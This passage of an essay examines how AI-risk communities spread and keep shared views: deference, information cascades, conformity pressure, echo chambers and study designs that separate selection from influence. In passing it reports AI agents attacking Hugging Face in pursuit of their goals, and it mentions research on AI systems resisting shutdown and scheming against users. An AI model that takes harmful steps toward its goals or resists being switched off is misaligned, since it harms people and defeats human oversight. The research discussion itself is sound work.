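Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may not share those scruples, since developers often reward a system for something slightly different from what they want. Thorstad accepts that this will happen to some degree but thinks capable models understand moral limits much better than the simple systems in the usual examples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model may act differently as an agent from how it says it would in a conversation. A month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was a long way from disempowering humanity, but it makes it harder to argue that capable systems won't take harmful steps towards their goals.

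*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests language models for signs of instrumental convergence and treats it as holding only under some conditions. It concludes that recent philosophical criticism changes what researchers need to show but doesn't remove the safety concern. So people who know the concept well still disagree about how much follows from it.

Thorstad knows instrumental convergence well and thinks the risks are overstated. We don't know how many machine-learning researchers are in the same position. Finding out would take a survey that asked respondents to explain the argument in their own words before saying whether they accept it. If most sceptics explained it correctly, ignorance would be a poor explanation for their scepticism. Field's explanation would look much stronger if most got it wrong and many of them changed their minds after reading a correct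 version.

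## How do communities spread and maintain shared views on AI risk?

Researchers can know the same arguments about AI risk and still disagree, as Thorstad and the people he criticises do. Why they so often agree with their own colleagues is harder to explain. Selection into communities accounts for some of that agreement, but members also influence one another, and can do so without offering new evidence.

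### Deference

Working through the case for and against AI risk takes a long time, so many people rely on someone who has already done it. This is often reasonable, just as accepting a doctor's diagnosis is usually wiser than working one out alone. But people can lose track of who is deferring to whom and count copies of one respected researcher's estimate as separate judgements. Averaging those opinions then gives that researcher's estimate too much weight.

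*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, an essay by a blogger who now works for the research organisation Forethought, defends the people whom effective altruists tend to follow. The blogger used to wonder whether anyone had vetted the movement's ideas about AI or whether people had just copied them, but lost most of that doubt after getting to know the movement's leaders and seeing how much analysis they did. This testimony has some value because outsiders can't easily see that work. But people who join a community and come to trust its leaders will usually think the trust is deserved, whether or not it is.

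One way to measure deference is to ask people for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considers what others think. If the second set of estimates is much closer together, deference explains much of the agreement. McLean (2024) took something like the first step in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewing 17 AI safety experts and asking them to avoid deferring to others as far as possible. The experts disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, they commonly mentioned insularity and too little independent thought. However, McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, so the interviews can't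 show how much the whole community disagrees.

Machine-learning researchers have their own authorities. In the mid-2010s Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared computing's Turing Award, all played down the danger, and a researcher who had never studied the question could sensibly have followed them. Hinton publicly changed his mind in 2023. If the field mainly deferred to him, its estimates should have risen, but the median in AI Impacts' survey later that year was 5%, the same as in 2022. This is some evidence against strong deference to any one famous person, though the test is crude because medians tend to stick at round numbers and researchers could have followed LeCun, who did not change his mind.

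### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because the judgments of those who spoke earlier seem to outweigh it. The group can end up wrong even when everyone in it behaves sensibly.

Suppose AI risk is either high or low, with even odds, and researchers announce their verdicts one after another. Each has a private signal, such as their own reading of the evidence, that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

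The first researcher follows their own signal. If the second researcher has the same signal, they announce the same verdict, and that side leads by two. If they have the opposite signal, the evidence is evenly balanced. Assuming people trust their own signal in a tie, the second researcher then announces the opposite verdict, and the count is level again.

Once one side leads by two, the next researcher has two earlier signals favoring that side and at most one, their own, against it. They follow the majority whatever their own signal is, so the next person learns nothing new from their verdict. Everyone who comes later is in the same position.

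The first two researchers are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5 = 20%

Adding more people doesn't make a cascade less likely to be wrong, because on average fewer than four of them reveal what they know before the copying starts. If seven people voted without hearing one another, the majority would be right 83% of the time, more often than a cascade of any size. With 101 independent voters, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. A thousand researchers who agree because of a cascade provide no more evidence than two who reached the same view independently.

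In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a laboratory test of information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices over their own evidence. Students took turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each heard the earlier guesses and saw one private draw, which had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible.

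No published study seems to have traced a cascade in opinions about AI risk, so the idea that cascades spread these opinions is inferred from other settings. Some of the conditions for a cascade are present, since people often state a p(doom) in public without giving reasons. But people on both sides also publish long arguments, and showing evidence can break a cascade. In the model, if the evidence favored the majority by two signals and someone revealed an opposing one, the lead would fall to one, and the next person would again have reason to use their own signal.

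### Hearing more arguments for one side

Discussion should reveal people's hidden reasons, but it can also expose them to more arguments for the majority's view than against it. Suppose there are ten good arguments for worrying about AI and ten against. In a group of eight worried people and two sceptics, each person presents one argument chosen at random from the ten for their side. Allowing for repeats, the group will hear an average of 5.7 different arguments for worrying and 1.9 against. A member who weighs them all fairly will probably leave more worried, even though nobody lied or pressured anyone. With eight sceptics and two worried people, the same process would make members more sceptical.

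Psychologists call the resulting shift group polarisation. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from a liberal city and small groups from a conservative city discuss climate change and two other political subjects. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more, even when they gave their views privately.

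Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with groups of AI researchers. The closest evidence is the effect of counterarguments on AI Impacts' readers, but they read alone. Members of a real discussion can also challenge a bad argument, which the example with ten people leaves out.

### The cost of disagreeing

People may keep quiet about a view because they expect others to think less of them for it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room, on Asch's instructions, gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they went along with the wrong answer a quarter as often.

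In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term AI questions at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and several other organisations. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

One person who commented on the results remembered feeling uneasy about a different survey, from August 2020. They wanted to give 65% to outcomes that they expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10%, and worried that this would make them or the community look a bit weird. They gave their real figures anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. But after two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, they noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for transformative AI arriving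 soon.

This person felt pressure to sound less worried, even inside a community known for worry. Another commenter doubted that such pressure explained much. If people understate their fears in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower averages than Bensinger's. One of them, the August 2020 survey, drew on several of the same organisations and had a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI.

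Bensinger thought the pressure might have raised estimates in his own survey, since respondents knew that he considered the risk high. His sample also included more of his colleagues at MIRI, who made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. MIRI staff gave a mean estimate of 80%, against about 21% for OpenAI staff. But even without MIRI staff and people who named no employer, the median in Bensinger's survey was 26%. The surveys also worded their questions differently, so comparing them can't show how far respondents adjusted their answers to suit an audience, and the commenter's account is evidence of only one case.

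Some users of LessWrong have described pressure in the opposite direction. One wrote that people get much further on the site by defending concern about AI than by dismissing it. A newcomer to the wider community found that two of its main ideas, instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, were close to doctrine, and that challenges to either were received coolly unless the case was very strong. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI could combine almost any goal with any level of intelligence. Another user replied to such complaints that members don't earn their living from forum votes, whereas academics who depart from the accepted view can lose a promotion.

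People risk more by disagreeing when their employer controls what they publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. A former employee also described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. If these accounts are typical, company researchers are more worried than their published work suggests.

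### Politeness among machine-learning researchers

A machine-learning researcher who took up AI safety early recalls that when he told people at conferences in about 2016 that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then name their own speciality. If he asked whether they worried about AI destroying the world, they typically replied that they mostly just thought about their own research. A few years earlier, people had been more openly hostile. He preferred politeness to mockery, but it seemed to him that people at the 2016 conferences were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

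People in these conversations may have hidden their worries because nobody else seemed alarmed, or they may not have been worried at all, and the conversations would sound the same either way. Someone who wants empirical evidence, as the researchers in Gates's reading study did, could hear the case for extinction and remain unworried because they found nothing in it to test.

Asking researchers what they think their colleagues believe can help tell these cases apart. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that did this in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 statements, then predicted what share of their peers would agree. The main sample was 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues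 in the previous three years.

Respondents misjudged their peers' views most on scaling. They predicted that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models had made this view seem more popular than it was. A researcher who adopted it because it seemed popular would have been following a belief that few colleagues held.

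Respondents' predictions about artificial general intelligence were much closer. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents correctly expected a fairly even split. They may have been accurate without knowing their colleagues' views well, since people who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%, which is close to the right answer when opinion is evenly divided. The same tendency would have made the error about scaling larger. Confidence did not indicate accuracy, since respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points.

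In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If worried researchers had successfully hidden their views, their peers should have expected a much lower figure. But only two statements were noticeably more divisive than respondents expected, and both were about the techniques that language processing will need, so it is unlikely that respondents greatly underestimated how many colleagues took catastrophe seriously. At least by 2022, then, researchers' silence about the risk probably did not come from a widespread belief that nobody else was worried. They may still have avoided the subject because it seemed remote from their work or awkward to raise.

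The sample was biased. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter, and 58% worked in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. The word "plausible" is also vague.

People outside natural language processing (NLP) may have misjudged the field's views more than its members did. A member of the survey team posted the results for readers interested in AI risk, under the title *Survey of NLP Researchers*. One of those readers had expected fewer NLP researchers to take artificial general intelligence seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic.

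### When doubters leave

A group's average estimate of AI risk can also shift when people leave, and one departure can lead to the next. Suppose five people put the risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, for an average of 25%. If the least worried person gets bored and leaves, the average rises to 30%. The person at 10% is now the most sceptical member, hears fewer people defend a low estimate, and may leave next. That would raise the average to about 37%. In a sceptical group, the most worried people would leave first and the average would fall.

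There is some first-hand evidence that people leave a community when they disagree with its views on AI. One former enthusiast for effective altruism, who doesn't expect artificial general intelligence soon, wrote that the movement's focus on it had left them disappointed, disturbed and alienated, and without a community in which they wanted to discuss such things. Nobody has counted how many people have left for this reason or compared their estimates with those of people who stayed.

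Employers could reinforce shared views on AI risk through hiring. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a new startup, the forum user casebash argued in *casebash's Shortform* that such organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. casebash saw value in employing people with diverse views to counter bias, but only if those less worried about AI didn't use what they learned to profit from speeding it up. Following this advice might reasonably protect an organisation's secrets, but an organisation that treats low concern about AI as a warning sign will lose some of the people most likely to notice when its forecasts are too gloomy. Similarly, a company that avoids hiring people who might resign in protest will lose some of those most likely to notice when it underestimates the risks.

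### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because none of their friends belong to it. In an echo chamber, members may hear the other side often but have learned to distrust it. Critics often use "bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. For example, a comment under *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls effective altruism a "filter bubble/echo chamber/ideological bunker".

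Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Hearing a good opposing argument can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing, or make matters worse if leaders have warned that outsiders would say exactly that. Someone who believes that warnings of extinction are marketing can dismiss each new warning as more marketing, and someone who believes that sceptics are protecting their salaries can dismiss each new objection in the same way. Distrust is sometimes justified, since some sources do have bad motives, but it becomes a problem if nothing the other side says or does could reduce it.

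In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community maintains its ideas. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who meets more people with the same assumptions at each step. The student joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

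The example involves selection as well as influence, because the student was looking for like-minded people from the start. The study describes how the community works, so it can't show how much any of these activities changed members' estimates. Other fields have similar channels. A machine-learning student has supervisors, textbooks, conferences and prizes, and perhaps few of them ever mention extinction.

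The study drew little discussion on LessWrong, where one reader complained that its opening described many activities but no clear main finding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees with the study that heavy reliance on trust and reputation could leave the community with a single way of thinking. It proposes rules to counter this, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

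Transformer reports that many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area share friends, homes and funders as well as offices. The largest funder, Open Phil, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to AI work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so its money does support some criticism of the community. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream conferences, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Researchers can form a bubble this way without being hostile towards anyone.

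Other accounts describe something more like an echo chamber, where people hear a warning but have a reason to ignore the person giving it. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the leading AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, but some deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a representative of an outdated approach. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. However, about half of the researchers in Gates's interviews who had never heard of AI alignment accepted an argument for it once they heard it, so a bubble describes their situation better than an echo chamber does.

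The split between AI safety and AI ethics is easier to measure. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same camp. Among safety researchers' ties, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers' ties, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a tie between the camps counts toward each camp's total but only once toward the overall total. If the camps had mixed freely, about half of all ties would have been within one camp.

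The method probably exaggerates the gap. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, they share half of the work that determines their labels, so they will tend to get the same label even if they chose each other at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels.

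Two of their other results suggest a milder divide.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the camps that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were about a fifth less likely to be linked than they would be if the labels were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few central authors. But most of that dependence remains when the labels are random, so it seems to reflect mainly how researchers in general write papers together.

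Co-authorship also can't show what people read or whom they trust. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human participants. Most of the sample came from a conference that brings the two fields together, so people who avoid the other field entirely were probably underrepresented.

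The way a field is defined can separate people who have nothing against each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members are expected to read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert. They argue that AI safety should include all work on preventing harm from AI, including bias and threats to privacy. A student trained under that definition would have more reason to read about both extinction risk and harms such as bias. But a survey of "AI safety researchers" would then include many people who rarely think about extinction, so the average level of concern about it might fall without anyone becoming less worried.

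### Can a close community be useful?

A close community has practical advantages. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who finds it much easier to recruit people he already knows than to vet strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers even a three-month wait for conference review very long in such a fast-moving field. A more fundamental argument for closeness is that it can keep an unpopular idea alive until someone tests it properly.

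In a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists choose between two treatments without knowing which is slightly better. In each round, every scientist tests the treatment they currently believe is better, shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the group usually agrees faster than a less connected group, but it settles on the worse treatment more often.

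Early results can mislead by chance. If all scientists see the same misleading results, they may all abandon the better treatment at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, those results spread more slowly, and someone is likely to still be testing the better treatment when its results improve. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers largely dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria, and the theory took about three decades to regain acceptance.

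Work on AI safety could be a similar case. Most academics considered it very fringe until recently, according to Krueger. If its early supporters had accepted the wider field's judgement in 2014, far fewer people might have been studying how to control AI when capable systems arrived. Now the subject is popular in computer science departments, and applications to one leading training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years. The idea survived long enough for others to take an interest, but its popularity doesn't show that high estimates of the risk of catastrophe are right.

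The defence applies equally to sceptics. If most researchers come to expect catastrophe, a close group of doubters could keep testing whether ordinary engineering will solve the problem. However, the model does not support isolation in general. In later simulations, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that sparse connections help mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equal and each test provides little data. In easier cases, more communication does no harm and saves time.

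Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation. Scientists who start with very strong beliefs will keep testing an unpopular treatment even when they can see everyone's results. But if the scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never stop disagreeing and so never settle on the better treatment, which is why separation has to be temporary to be useful.

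The model also assumes that every scientist keeps getting results from the world. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction, so communities that expect it and communities that rule it out could both go a long time without meeting evidence that forces them to change their view. Experiments on existing AI systems, such as tests of whether a system resists being switched off, are the nearest substitute. But these need interpretation, and one group of researchers has warned that a small set of like-minded authors writes most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their users. Having sceptics design some of the same experiments would reduce that problem if each side agreed beforehand which results would count against it.

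## How can selection into a community be told apart from its influence?

A community may have many members who are worried about AI because it changes their minds or because worried people are the ones who join. A survey taken at one moment can't show which happened, however many people answer it.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 10% are concerned about AI risk and nobody changes their mind. A community attracts 20% of the concerned people and 2% of the others, so it gains 200 concerned members (0.20 × 1,000) and 180 unconcerned ones (0.02 × 9,000). Through selection alone, 53% of its 380 members are concerned, compared with 8% of the people outside.

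Now suppose the community recruits 380 people without regard to their views, from a population in which about 8% are concerned. Around 32 recruits are concerned when they join, and the community then convinces 168 of the others.

| | Selection only | Influence only |
|---|---|---|
| Members who were concerned before joining | 200 of 380 (53%) | 32 of 380 (8%) |
| Members who are concerned now | 200 of 380 (53%) | 200 of 380 (53%) |
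| Outsiders who are concerned now | 800 of 9,620 (8%) | 800 of 9,620 (8%) |

Surveying these people today would produce the same answers in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a record of what members thought before they joined. If that record showed that 120 recruits (32%) were already concerned, selection would account for a little over half of the gap and influence for the rest. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptical department, which could either attract doubters or produce them. The correlation that Field found between unfamiliarity and low concern also fits several explanations, because it came from one survey.

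### The reflection problem

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) shows why researchers usually can't solve this problem by measuring how closely each person's view follows their group's average, even when no hidden trait distinguishes one group's members from another's.

Suppose that each member's estimate of AI risk combines their own assessment with a pull from the group:

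member's estimate = own assessment + pull × group average

If the group average is 20% and the pull is zero, members' own assessments also average 20%. If the pull is 0.5, their own assessments average 10%, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If it is 0.9, they average 2%. A researcher who sees only the 20% can't tell whether members reached it independently or raised one another's estimates from an average of 2%. Manski calls this the reflection problem, because the group average reflects the same views it is supposed to explain.

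Data on members' backgrounds help only if those backgrounds are moderately related to group membership. For example, technical training might affect people's estimates. If everyone in one group has it and nobody in the other does, its effect can't be separated from the group's. If training is equally common in both groups, it produces no difference between their averages, so comparing those averages can't show how much training affects estimates.

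Researchers also need to know whose opinions matter to each person. A safety researcher at an AI company might be influenced by colleagues, old university friends or a forum, and Manski shows that researchers can't tell which from data on people's behaviour. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem can be solved when people pay attention to more than one group, but researchers would still have to know which groups. Manski concludes that research on social influence will still need experiments and people's own accounts of why they act as they do.

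### When friends already agreed

Another approach is to follow friendships over time and see whether one person's view predicts a friend's later view. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this doesn't generally work either, because the data can't separate influence between people who know each other ("contagion") from the tendency of similar people to become friends ("homophily").

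Suppose Ana and Ben became friends because both enjoy speculative arguments, a trait nobody measured. Ben is worried about AI this year, and Ana becomes worried next year.

```
 Ana's taste for              Ben's taste for
 speculation ---> FRIENDSHIP <--- speculation
      |                                |
      v                                v
 Ana's view                       Ben's view
 next year  <---- influence? ---- this year
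```

People who like speculative arguments are more likely to become worried about AI, so Ben's worry suggests that he likes such arguments, and his friendship with Ana suggests that she does too. Ben's view this year therefore predicts Ana's view next year, even if he never mentions AI to her. Adjusting for Ana's view this year doesn't solve the problem, because her taste for speculation will keep affecting what she thinks.

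Some researchers had proposed looking for influence in one-sided friendships. If Ana names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, they reasoned, his behaviour should predict hers better than hers predicts his. Shalizi and Thomas also tested this idea by simulating networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped both friendships and behaviour, but nobody influenced anybody. The predicted imbalance still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 simulations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

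Influence between friends can also be mistaken for an effect of the type of person someone is. In another simulation, people tended to befriend others of their own type, started with opinions decided by a coin flip, and then copied their friends at random. Eventually, one type mostly held one opinion and the other type mostly held the other. In one run, the link between type and opinion later reversed. In the same way, a survey could find that philosophers are more worried about AI than engineers even if nothing about philosophy makes people worry. A few philosophers might have been worried by chance at the start, and others might have copied them because philosophers mostly know other philosophers.

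Friends may also change in the same way because something happened to both of them. Shalizi and Thomas give the example of two friends who jump off the same bridge because it is collapsing. Similarly, two colleagues might both change their views on AI risk after reading about the attack on Hugging Face on the same day.

The proof allows influence to be separated from selection if researchers can measure every trait that affects both friendships and views. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) argues that this is rarely possible, because such data are expensive to collect and existing network data are very unlikely to include enough traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics. Some of the influence it found could still have been homophily on a characteristic outside those 46.

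### Recording views before people join

A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions at several times, supplies the missing first row of the table. Researchers can then compare how much joiners changed with how much other people changed over the same period:

estimated influence = change among joiners − change among non-joiners

This calculation assumes that joiners would have changed as much as non-joiners if they had stayed out. But someone whose worry is already growing is more likely to sign up for a course on AI safety, and that worry might have kept growing without the course. Measuring people's worry at least twice before they join would show whether it was already growing.

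Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) used this design for EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees beforehand and non-attendees in the two months afterward, then contacted both groups again about six months after the conference. One question asked how much priority the movement should give AI risk, on a scale from 0 to 4. The change in answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. The same was true of every other measure except donations, where the difference probably came from the wording of the question.

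Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys, after about 42% of each group dropped out. A reader calculated that a study of this size would detect a difference of 0.2 points less than 25% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 people per group. The result is evidence that the conference did not greatly change most attendees' priorities, but the study could easily have missed a modest change. Before the conference, attendees also knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask them a favour, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, so the community may already have had much of its influence on them.

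A survey given at the start of a program often comes too late to record people's views before the community influenced them. For example, someone who applies for a fellowship may already have spent two years listening to podcasts about AI risk, so their first-day answers may reflect that influence.

### What AI safety courses have measured

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined 17 programmes that prepare people for careers in AI safety. None had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. When programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' guesses.

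ARENA, a technical course in London, surveyed all 29 participants at the start and end of its round in January and February 2026. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. It rose from 7.7 to 8.4 in the previous round and from 7.9 to 8.4 in the one before that. Participants in all three rounds were already close to the top of the scale when they arrived, which is unsurprising because ARENA advertises mainly to people who know something about AI safety and chooses participants partly for how likely they are to work on it. The question is about careers, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the course changed anyone's estimate of AI risk.

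The organisers of a 2022 online alignment course recorded what people were doing before they took part. Of the 342 people they accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety, and 123 were by early 2024. But 85 of the 105 who had moved into the field had said in their applications that they wanted to. The organisers credit the course with bringing in most of the other 20. They base this on those people's earlier plans and later survey answers, which can't show how many would have found the field anyway as it grew.

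At MATS, a research fellowship, 30% of the alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so the programme's results may partly reflect whom it selected.

Harvard's first AI safety course, in autumn 2025, drew 274 expressions of interest. Its staff chose students by their interest, their background and how well they reproduced an AI safety result. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, some students said in a questionnaire that they felt better informed but that their overall position had not radically changed. Only 21 of 69 students answered the questionnaire, and staff asked for students' views only at the end of the course. Kestin and Soares, by contrast, polled their Harvard lecture audience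 both before and after the lecture.

Selection is less of a problem in courses that people take for reasons other than an interest in AI risk. *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI* describes a teacher who spent three sessions on the danger of AI with each of two college classes. Afterwards, students expected AI to have a larger and worse impact, and the shift was statistically significant. A reader objected that a competent professor who believed in almost any threat could make students more worried about it, and called for control groups. A good control would be a parallel class that spent three sessions on a different threat, which would show how much students' views of AI change when the teacher is alarmed about something else.

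Other data exist but are not public. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser offered to share, only privately, data on participants' attitudes before and after the first two Alignment Jams, which are short AI safety research events.

### Drawing lots for places

If a programme chose at random among its suitable applicants, the people who got in and those who didn't would be alike on average, even in traits nobody had thought to measure. If the two groups later differed by more than chance could explain, the difference would come from the programme. Experiments that assign people headlines or short texts at random already remove selection, but they test the effect of a few minutes of reading rather than of belonging to a community.

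Comparing the draw's winners and losers works only if the losers mostly go without what the programme provides. If they read the same material on their own, the programme will seem to have less influence than it does. Disappointment could bias the result in the other direction. A commenter on Fodor and Tidmarsh's study noted that rejection from conferences has pushed some people away from effective altruism. If losing the draw did the same and made people less worried about AI, the programme would seem to have raised concern more than it did.

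Organisers also dislike turning away their best applicants. When a reader with experience in global health suggested that MATS randomise one round of admissions, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that every cohort counts because artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away. As a compromise, Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest randomly admitting half of about 60 borderline applicants to a large conference. But 30 people per group would be far too few to detect a small change, and borderline applicants may respond differently from the most committed ones.

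### Applicants who just missed out

Programmes can learn something about their influence without choosing participants by lot. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports that there are far more applicants than places, and many programmes give each applicant a score. If the cut-off is 70 points, people who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 71 get in. A regression discontinuity design tests for a jump in later outcomes at the cut-off. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recommends this design, with full-time work on AI safety after 18 months as the main outcome, but researchers could also use it to study applicants' estimates of AI risk.

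The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. That assumption fails if reviewers raise a score from 69 to 71 because an applicant seems especially worried about AI. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be worse, since programmes such as ARENA deliberately favour people who seem committed to safety.

There is some evidence that small differences in application scores do little to predict performance. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, found in a review of one course that 20% of the strongest participants had been rated only "neutral" when they applied, compared with 25% of all participants. But applicants on either side of the cut-off could be equally able and still differ in how worried they are about AI risk, so researchers would need to ask them about it before the decision.

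Small cohorts are another obstacle. Suppose a typical programme has 15 applicants just above its cut-off and 15 just below. Reaching 200 on each side would take 13 or 14 programmes, nearly as many as the audit covered. Rejected applicants may also join a different programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* provides template letters that redirect them and help them build their skills. This is good for the applicants but would narrow the difference researchers are trying to measure.

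### Accidents that keep people apart

An outside event can sometimes separate selection from influence, as a lottery would. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to study 29,000 articles and estimated that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. The cancellation did not depend on the quality of the articles, so selection is an unlikely explanation for the effect.

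A cancelled AI safety conference or a course that lost its venue could provide similar evidence about beliefs. The disruption must affect people's views only by keeping them from meeting, and without it, their views must have been likely to change in the same way as the comparison group's. Moving the conference online would weaken the test, and a major AI incident in the same month would too if one group followed the news more closely than the other.

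News such as the Hugging Face attack also arrives suddenly, but it is less useful for telling selection from influence because it gives both members and outsiders new evidence about AI. If members then become more worried than outsiders, the community may have influenced how they interpreted the news, or it may have attracted people who would have interpreted it that way anyway.

### Newcomers, veterans and people who leave

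A single survey is enough to compare new members with long-standing ones. If both groups are equally worried, that suggests selection, and if long-standing members are much more worried, that suggests influence. This holds only if today's new members resemble the long-standing members as they were when they joined, and if the people who have since left were typical of those who joined when they did.

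The same comparison can test whether machine-learning research makes people less worried. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from human-level AI than more experienced researchers did. Working in the field may have made the experienced researchers less worried. But people who entered the field in 2020 may also have been more worried from the start than those who entered in 2005, or the most worried of the earlier entrants may have left.

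A better comparison within a group uses people whom members haven't met yet. Colleagues who will arrive next year can't have influenced a newcomer's views today. If those views are closer to current colleagues' views than to future colleagues' views, the difference is a rough measure of influence, provided that the group hasn't changed the kind of person it recruits.

When doubters leave a group, its members become more worried on average, which can also be mistaken for influence. The effect could be large, since many people drop out. In AIS Collab Germany, a programme of AI safety discussion groups, only about half of the participants stayed engaged throughout.

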